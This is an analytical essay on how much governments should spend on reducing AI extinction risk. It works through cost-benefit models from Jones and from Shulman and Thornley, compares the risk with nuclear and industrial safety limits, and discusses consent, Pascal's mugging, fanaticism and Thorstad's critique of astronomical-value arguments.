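The full model replaces the guess of 0.01 with an assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable part that remained, and so on. Jones then calculates the best share of GDP to spend in each of the ten years, counting only the interests of people alive today unless otherwise stated.

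| Assumptions | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In the remaining third it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. By Jones's approximation, spending nothing is best if the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the risk stays at 1% but spending is only a fifth as effective.

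These figures come from a March 2025 draft. Jones repeated the simulation results in slides that August, and they appear again in an interview by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones claims more modestly that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years totals about 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth about $33,000, and even eliminating the risk would be worth only $100,000.

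The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income over ten-year periods but values life in multiples of one year's consumption, so it overstates the value of life relative to spending by a factor of ten. If both use the same period, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, because even the first dollar buys less than fifty cents' worth of safety. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above roughly 2.4%, or if the first dollars were about 2.4 times as effective as Jones assumes. Spending nothing would also be best in more than a third of the simulations.

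The simple formula needs the same correction. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP, or 0.18% a year if the spending is spread over ten years. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so this is still some $56 billion a year. For comparison, Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation. The corrected figures still support spending much more than $20 million, but not 8% or 16% of GDP. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh nevertheless cited the 8% figure in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

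### How much safety can money buy?

The correction matters so much because the model assumes that spending does little to reduce the risk. Nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the 0.01 in the simple formula and the 0.75% in the full model are both guesses. They also imply very different results. At the baseline optimum, the effectiveness of spending in the full model is 0.275, more than 27 times the figure in the simple formula.

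It is also more useful to calculate how much risk a given programme would have to remove to be worth its cost than to start from what a whole year's GDP would achieve. Nobody could usefully spend $31 trillion on AI safety. A government is more likely to be choosing whether to spend $1 billion or $10 billion, and the first projects it funds should be the most promising.

Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It includes better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control diplomacy, and research on aligning AI systems and understanding how they work. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion and cut the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as killing at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

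Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. For a population of 330 million, the package would therefore prevent at least 181,500 expected American deaths. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of a statistical life, $7 million, and a high discount rate of 7% a year:

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

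$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefits exceed the costs even on these cautious assumptions. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. They don't count deaths prevented in other countries, which would raise the benefits further.

However, Shulman and Thornley allow only a small part of this money, at most $10 billion, for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. On their cautious figures, the $10 billion would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself. If the risk from AI over the decade is 1%, the money would have to remove less than a five-hundredth of it. If the risk is 0.1%, it would have to remove about a sixtieth. If the risk is one in a million, removing all of it would be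 worth only about $650 million, so a $10 billion programme could not pay for itself.

A five-hundredth sounds small, but any given programme might not achieve it. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate for the whole package by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours. They say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes their belief clear but is not evidence for it. Their case for the pandemic measures is firmer because pandemics have a historical record, which AI catastrophes lack. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as Covid-19 per century, and the pandemic measures would be worth their cost if they prevented only a fifth of those.

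Research money might also do little if companies keep racing. Jones told Gilson that each company can reason that slowing down would change nothing, and that it may as well stay in the race if it thinks it is safer than its rivals. Jones has suggested taxing the specialised chips that run AI to pay for safety research. Jones has also suggested international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. Measures that slow AI down would cost little public money, but they would delay any benefits the technology might bring.

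### Leaving out future generations

Many people who write about existential risk argue that even a slight reduction in the risk would be enormously valuable, because extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise have been born, perhaps trillions of people. Shulman and Thornley sympathise with this view, known as longtermism, but they think governments don't need it and couldn't act on it consistently.

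They estimate that people already alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Counting only these people reduces the benefits of their package from $646 billion to about $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs. Voters who don't care about future generations therefore have a reason to support it.

The appeal to the far future would justify much more than this package. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should accept severe hardship now for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley suggest that it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a very small chance of causing extinction, or build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from the world, ready to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and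 cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to pay for these measures. Voters would soon remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley see moral objections to imposing such policies on people who reject them.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley recommend that longtermists ask governments to base policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than on the far future. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much, because governments now spend so little that most of the effective measures would pass the test. Longtermists could still try to persuade the public to pay for measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges for survivors.

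One problem with cost-benefit analysis is that it discounts future benefits at a fixed yearly rate. Leigh points out that a rate of 5%, applied to lives, would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today combined. Discounting hardly affects a programme that prevents deaths within ten years, but it gives almost no weight to the distant future, whether or not voters would agree.

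### When the benefits justify the risk

The same method can also support building dangerous AI. Jones's spending model assumes that companies will develop the technology, but in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers whether they should develop it.

In the simplest version of one economic model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times average annual consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra purchases matter less to them and extra years of life matter more.

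How much risk people should accept depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. Under log utility, a common assumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. They should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If wellbeing instead levels off towards a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio of yearly growth to yearly risk is only five, and they should never switch the AI on, even under log utility.

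A second version, with a single decision and a single moment of danger, gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting in return for AI's benefits. The parameter γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines.

| | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 (log utility) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
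| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

People whose benefit from extra consumption falls quickly would accept only a small risk of extinction for even unlimited wealth, but a much larger one for longer lives. If AI halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years, and a person with γ = 3 would accept about a one-in-four chance of extinction. Giving more weight to future generations can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because those generations would also live longer.

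Every figure in the table is higher than 1%, so by this reasoning, someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects growth of 10% a year should want people to build the AI. That person could also support spending a lot to make it safer, because lowering the risk would still be valuable. But a 1% risk would not justify a permanent ban unless the expected benefits are much smaller than Jones supposes, or people object to the risk for reasons that the model leaves out.

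Jones admits that his model leaves out a good deal. It compares using AI now with never using it, although waiting until the technology is safer might be better than either. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse. The simplest version assumes no growth without AI, which exaggerates how much people would lose by doing without it. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and finds that people should then run the AI for a shorter time, or in some cases not at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* summarises a related model by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in which people would devote very large resources to safety and in some cases would rather not develop the technology.

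### Limits on acceptable risk

Cost-benefit analysis alone would allow a company to expose its neighbours to almost any danger if the gains were large enough. Safety regulators often set limits on risk as well. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published the first version of its framework in February 1988, after an inquiry into a nuclear power station. The HSE wanted the public to have an accurate account of industrial risks and how they were controlled.

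The framework sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk in the middle group is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the upper limit of tolerable risk for members of the public at a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year.

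A 1% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's yearly chance of dying from it is the same, and that is ten times the British limit. A risk of 0.1% over ten years would be at the limit.

The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a stricter goal for people who live near a power plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents. Road accidents kill about 1 in 8,000 Americans a year, and a thousandth of that is 1 in 8 million. Including other kinds of accident raises the permitted risk somewhat, but it stays far below 1 in 1,000.

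The NRC has also considered targets for the accidents themselves. NRC (1997) describes an objective for severe damage to a reactor core, and an earlier NRC document discusses a proposed guideline for large releases of radioactive material.

| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Human extinction, if the risk is 1% over ten years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public from an industrial hazard (British upper limit) | 1 in 10,000 |
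| Severe core damage at one reactor (American objective) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large radioactive release from one reactor (proposed American guideline) | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If these standards applied to AI, a 1% risk would be unacceptable, and developers would still be expected to reduce a 0.1% risk wherever they reasonably could. But the comparison is less exact than it looks in the table. Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while the 1% for AI is a matter of judgement. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%, or roughly 1 in 1,500 a year. If it killed exactly a tenth, each person's risk would be about 1 in 15,000 a year, just inside the British limit,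 but the risk would be well outside that limit if everyone died.

Limits on individual risk, like expected loss, don't account for how many people would die at once. The British limit looks too lenient for extinction because it was meant for hazards that the rest of the country would survive.

There is a further problem with applying a limit to each product separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and put his own at 2%. The mathematician Olle Häggström warns against using such a number to approve individual models. As Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out, a company that accepts a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and its competitors would do the same. After 35 such releases,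 the chance that humanity had survived them all would be slightly below one half:

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

A limit on AI would therefore have to cover the combined risk from all developers, and somebody would have to divide it among them.

Defenders of rapid development can reply that safety regulators do consider benefits. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* says that society must balance safety against the benefits it would otherwise forgo. Under the NRC's goals, nuclear power should also be no more dangerous than other practical ways of generating electricity. For AI, the alternatives would be slower development, or narrower systems built for purposes such as medical research. If those could provide most of the benefits at a much lower risk, a 1% risk from general-purpose systems would be hard to defend even if the benefits were very large.

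### Risk without consent

Häggström imagines a family in a taxi approaching a drawbridge that is starting to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible family would refuse. Häggström thinks the heads of AI companies have a stronger duty to hold back than the driver. AI's benefits are far greater than saving five minutes, but far more lives are at risk, nobody knows the probability, and the companies, unlike the driver, haven't asked the people they would put at risk.

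This objection holds even if the benefits outweigh the harms. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling adult just because the operation would probably do more good than harm. By the same reasoning, a company may not expose 8 billion people to a 1% chance of death on the grounds that most of them would gain.

Taken literally, though, a right to refuse would stop almost everything. Driving to work imposes a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and power stations and aircraft endanger people on the ground. Häggström refers to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who considered whether informed consent could extend from medicine to large engineering projects. Giving every person a veto would block all such projects. Without one, some people would face a risk they had not agreed to, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent.

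Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. Häggström's later essay *Full speed ahead!* proposes that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. No institution could currently hold such a vote. Even if one could, a majority of one generation would be deciding for the minority who voted against, and for children.

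The main reply is that people have not consented to the alternative either. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die of something else, most of them within a few decades. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and rejects the usual comparison to Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe.

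A simple model illustrates the point. Suppose that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's death rate, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that everyone dies, building superintelligence raises average life expectancy whenever

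(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%. At a risk of 1%, success would need to add only about five months.

Life expectancy is an average, so it can rise even if almost everyone dies. In the model, going ahead raises it even at a risk of 96%, because there is a small chance that people will live for centuries. Few people would take that gamble for themselves or their children. Bostrom's more elaborate versions of the model allow for the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that the paper examines a moral standpoint that counts only people who already exist, and that he would not endorse it all things considered.

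At a risk of 1%, however, the argument does not depend on such extreme gambles, and it limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Removing a 1% chance of extinction would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. If superintelligence would immediately end all other deaths, a delay that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about 15 months. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the delay could last almost 13 years. In Bostrom's models, which usually start with higher risks, the best course is often to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly before full deployment.

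Häggström replies that Bostrom never mentions consent. Patients who choose risky surgery decide for themselves after a doctor has explained the odds, whereas a company that builds superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström also doubts that people's preferences resemble those in Bostrom's model. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many also care about their grandchildren and later generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

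Going ahead and waiting would also benefit different people. A terminally ill patient might reasonably accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for a cure next year, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait for a safer system. In Jones's model of growth and risk, poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people because extra income would do more for them. An AI system would expose all of them to the same danger, so they could not each choose their own level of risk.

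## Does the argument hold when the probability is tiny and the stakes almost unlimited?

When a cost-benefit analysis counts only people now alive, some risks are too small to spend much money on. That limit disappears if the analysis also counts everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, then saves an expected 100 million lives:

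10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

This is the most conservative of Bostrom's estimates. If future minds run mostly on computers and spread through space, there could be 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion people today.

The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who sees nothing bad in a happy person never being born can reject the argument, because on that view extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. Bostrom sides with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the deaths of the last 1% would make a much greater difference than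 the deaths of the first 99%, because civilisation has existed for only a few thousand years and could last for a billion.

Bostrom describes 10% to 20% as a typical estimate of the total existential risk this century among people who have studied it. The tiny number in his calculation is the reduction in risk that a particular effort might achieve, not the danger itself.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, named a version with finite rewards "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*.

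A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will keep such a promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal sensibly answers that a promise of 20,000 livres is much harder to believe than a promise of 100. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will deliver, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain, in happy days, is:

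(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99

Pascal always maximises expected value and thinks that twice as many happy days are twice as good. He finds no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over his wallet.

He could have repeated his earlier answer, that bigger promises are less believable. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, explains why this might not be enough. According to a common formalization of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is. But a short description can specify an enormous number. In a notation invented by Donald Knuth, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, while 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The extra symbol makes the promise only slightly more complicated, so its probability falls slightly while the payoff grows enormously.

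Pascal could also reply that some other stranger might reward him just as lavishly for keeping the wallet. If he has no more evidence for one reward than for the other, they cancel out, and he should keep his 10 livres. But the mugger's promise is some evidence that he will pay, and with payoffs this large, even slightly stronger evidence for one reward is enough to decide the choice.

In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. The stranger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, with no need for magic. This argument is close to Bostrom's calculation about extinction, so anyone who accepts that calculation should be able to explain why they would not buy the beer.

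### A chain of good trades

The obvious response, that no prize can make up for a sufficiently small chance of winning it, is surprisingly hard to maintain, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

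| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an excellent deal, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The reasoning behind the chain has three premises:

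1. It is always worth accepting a slightly lower chance of a prize if the prize grows enough.
2. Enough slight reductions will bring the chance from certainty down to any level above zero.
3. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Together, the premises imply that for any guaranteed benefit, however good, and any chance, however small, some prize would be large enough to make the chance the better option. Beckstead and Thomas call this view recklessness, and other philosophers call it fanaticism. Premise 2 is arithmetic, so anyone who rejects fanaticism has to reject premise 1 or 3.

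Premise 3, known as transitivity, is hard to give up. Suppose a person prefers each new ticket to the previous one but prefers the original ticket to the last. The devil could charge a small fee for every trade and another for returning the original ticket, leaving the person with the same ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, but they accept that their paradox gives some reason to doubt it.

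Rejecting premise 1 means refusing one of the devil's trades, however large the next prize is. The most natural reason to refuse is that extra years eventually add little value. Someone might think, for example, that ten billion happy years are almost as good as any lifespan could be. If offered two bets on a coin flip, one might give ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and the other 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. This person could give up the far longer life to avoid the risk of one more second of misery.

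Levelling off is even less plausible when other people's lives are at stake. Beckstead and Thomas describe a scheme with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose the scheme is changed so that, within that 10%, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. That seems clearly better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the scheme has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who would refuse a drop from 10% to 9.9%, however many more lives it could save, must therefore object to at least one of these changes.

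### In defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor who can give $2,000 to a malaria charity or to speculative physics research. The donation to the charity would certainly save one life, while the donation to research would have a minute chance of one day allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, however small the chance, a conclusion most people find absurd.

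Wilkinson argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a 1% risk from AI. They give less support to fanaticism, because people who are wrong to ignore a 1% chance could still be right to ignore a chance of one in a quadrillion.

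Another of Wilkinson's arguments involves the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society that historians know little about. Suppose someone judges actions by the total value of everything that ever happens, including the past, and prefers a certain benefit to a tiny chance of a vast one. They are unsure how good life was in the Indus Valley. If their uncertainty is wide enough, and of the right kind, the gamble gives at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total, and sometimes a better chance. It would be hard to deny that the gamble is then better. But if they could find out exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was, they would go back to preferring the safe option, whatever the answer. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational to choose the gamble while knowing that any possible discovery would change one's mind.

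This works only if the uncertainty is enormous. If the gamble has a one-in-a-billion chance of success and the safe option saves one life, the uncertainty must span on the order of a billion lives. Uncertainty about the Indus Valley might not be that large, though Wilkinson notes that uncertainty about life on other planets could be.

Fanaticism has strange consequences of its own. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A fanatic who won any of these prizes would give it up to play again. Beckstead and Thomas also show that a fanatic should value any chance of an infinite reward above every finite good. They imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If its people were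 fanatics, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia, and would keep looking even as success seemed less and less likely.

A person who is unsure about fanaticism may still have to act on it. Some philosophers think people should treat uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on this approach, anyone who gives even a little credence to a fanatical theory must act like a fanatic. They suggest this may be a reason to reject the approach. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* recommends a middle position, in which a person may have no preference between the certain good and the tiny chance.

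### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Nick Smith have defended versions of this idea. Monton argues that maximising expected value works well for a gamble that somebody can repeat many times, but people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-ten-quadrillion gamble to pay off. Wilkinson replies that moral progress depends on the choices of countless people, so some of their long shots will succeed. But for this reply to apply to Pascal's mugger, roughly ten quadrillion people would have to hand over their wallets.

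Smith argues that people with limited time cannot calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any sensible rule must let them treat a number very close to zero as zero. Wilkinson objects that the same leniency would apply to each new limit, so if people may ignore a probability of ε, they may also ignore 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually any probability. Smith's preferred version avoids ruling out real possibilities by setting the limit below the smallest probability in any choice with finitely many outcomes, but a limit that low would not let Pascal ignore the mugger.

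Any fixed limit below which probabilities are ignored is also arbitrary. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 counts in full, and a large enough prize can make it worth any sacrifice. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such a gamble is almost as objectionable as one just below the limit.

Another problem with ignoring tiny probabilities is that the result depends on how outcomes are divided. If the devil offers a 50% chance of ten happy years, we can count that as one likely outcome or as countless slightly different ones, each extremely improbable. An AI catastrophe could likewise begin at any of several companies, on any day of the decade, and by many different routes. Even if the total risk is 5%, each precise scenario may have a chance of less than one in a million, and someone who ignored every scenario below that limit would ignore the whole risk.

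Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking all outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the list, except to break ties, instead of ignoring individual outcomes. A 5% risk of catastrophe would then count, however many separate outcomes it was split into. But the cutoff would still be arbitrary. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that fell just below it would be no better than a chance of creating one life that fell just above it.

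Ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugger, but it might not defeat Bostrom's argument. The online summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* presents a defence of longtermism that allows small probabilities to be ignored.

### The dismal theorem

Economists have faced a similar problem in climate policy. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that existing knowledge cannot put narrow enough limits on how much damage climate change might do, and that new data does not fully solve this. The resulting probability distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss then has no upper limit, and neither does the amount that society should be willing to pay to avoid it,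 a result called the dismal theorem.

A simplified example shows how a sum of this kind can grow forever. Suppose that the harm to people's wellbeing doubles every time their consumption halves. There is a 1-in-100 chance that consumption falls by half, with a harm of 2, and each further halving is half as likely as the one before:

2 × 1/100 + 4 × 1/200 + 8 × 1/400 + … = 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 + …

As in the St Petersburg gamble, the total has no limit. If each further halving is only a quarter as likely as the one before, the tail is thinner and the total is finite:

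2 × 1/100 + 4 × 1/400 + 8 × 1/1,600 + … = 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 + … = 0.04

Both cases start with the same 1-in-100 chance. They differ in how quickly the later probabilities fall, which is extremely hard to learn from experience because such events are so rare.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of probability distribution. But he finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty do not meet. Nordhaus (2010) explains that these conditions concern the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Where they are met, he says, ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot be used. In the example, either a thinner tail or a limit on the harm is enough to make the total finite. If consumption cannot halve more than ten times, the first total stops at 0.2.

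For people now alive, the value of a statistical life limits how much it is worth spending to remove a risk. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss would be worth $80 million. This amount is finite and shrinks in proportion to the risk. Justifying unlimited spending on AI safety would therefore require a different way of valuing death, or an unlimited number of future lives.

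### How much of the future is at stake?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, but thinks the astronomical figures are far too high. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people will exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century, but many of the people who think the future is so valuable put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

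Preventing extinction this century therefore doesn't secure a billion years of civilisation. It gives humanity a chance to face the dangers of the next century, and then of the one after that. If the risk is the same in every century, a civilisation that survives this one can expect to last for 1/r centuries, counting this one, where r is the risk per century. That is 5 centuries if the risk is 20%, and 100 if it is 1%. Now take Bostrom's population of a billion people per century and his reduction of 1 in 100 million, but suppose that the reduction applies only to this century:

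If the risk is 20%: 10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹ = 50 lives

If the risk is 1%: 10⁻⁸ × 100 × 10⁹ = 1,000 lives

Bostrom's figure was 100 million lives. On these assumptions, that is too high by a factor of two million in the first case and 100,000 in the second, because background risk persists.

The future is worth less if the background risk is high, so pessimism about risk can weaken the case for prevention. Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that cutting this century's risk in half is worth the same whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. Halving a 20% risk adds a 10% chance of a future that lasts 5 centuries on average, and halving a 2% risk adds a 1% chance of one that lasts 50, so each is worth half a century. Removing this century's risk completely would be worth one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

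More optimistic assumptions raise these values less than one might expect. Suppose the risk is 20% per century. Thorstad calculates that reducing it by a tenth in every century from now on would be worth only five ninths as much as this century. If each century were much more valuable than the last, with the tenth from now worth a hundred times as much as this one, reducing this century's risk alone by a tenth would be worth about four and a half times as much as this century.

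The future population may also be much smaller than Bostrom supposes. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates stay below replacement and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. With 30 billion future people, reducing the risk by 1 in 100 million would save 300 expected lives even if there were no background risk. Birth rates could recover, perhaps because groups with large families make up more of the population or because technology makes it easier to raise children. Thorstad doubts both, but a projection over many centuries is not firm evidence.

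Thorstad's argument has one important exception. The future could still be astronomically valuable if the present is an unusually dangerous period and humanity will be very safe afterwards. The table assumes a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period and shows how many centuries of human life a one-tenth reduction in this century's risk would be worth.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
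|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The reduction is worth a great deal only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad sees little reason to expect this. The usual arguments for expecting it are that humanity will become wiser or that richer societies will spend more on safety, but new technologies could bring new dangers just as quickly.

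AI might end the dangerous period. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could perhaps protect them from pandemics, wars and later technologies. If so, developing AI safely would also make the rest of the future safe. Thorstad mentions this possibility but leaves it aside because it raises too many difficult questions about AI. The largest estimates of what is at stake may therefore depend on believing that superintelligence would be extremely good at protecting humanity, as well as capable of destroying it.

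### Is AI a Pascal's mugging?

People who dismiss worries about AI as a Pascal's mugging sometimes confuse the chance that a catastrophe will happen with the chance that a particular effort will prevent it. The reference entry *Pascal's mugging* points out that the term applies only when the probability is very small, and that people sometimes misapply it to anything with high stakes.

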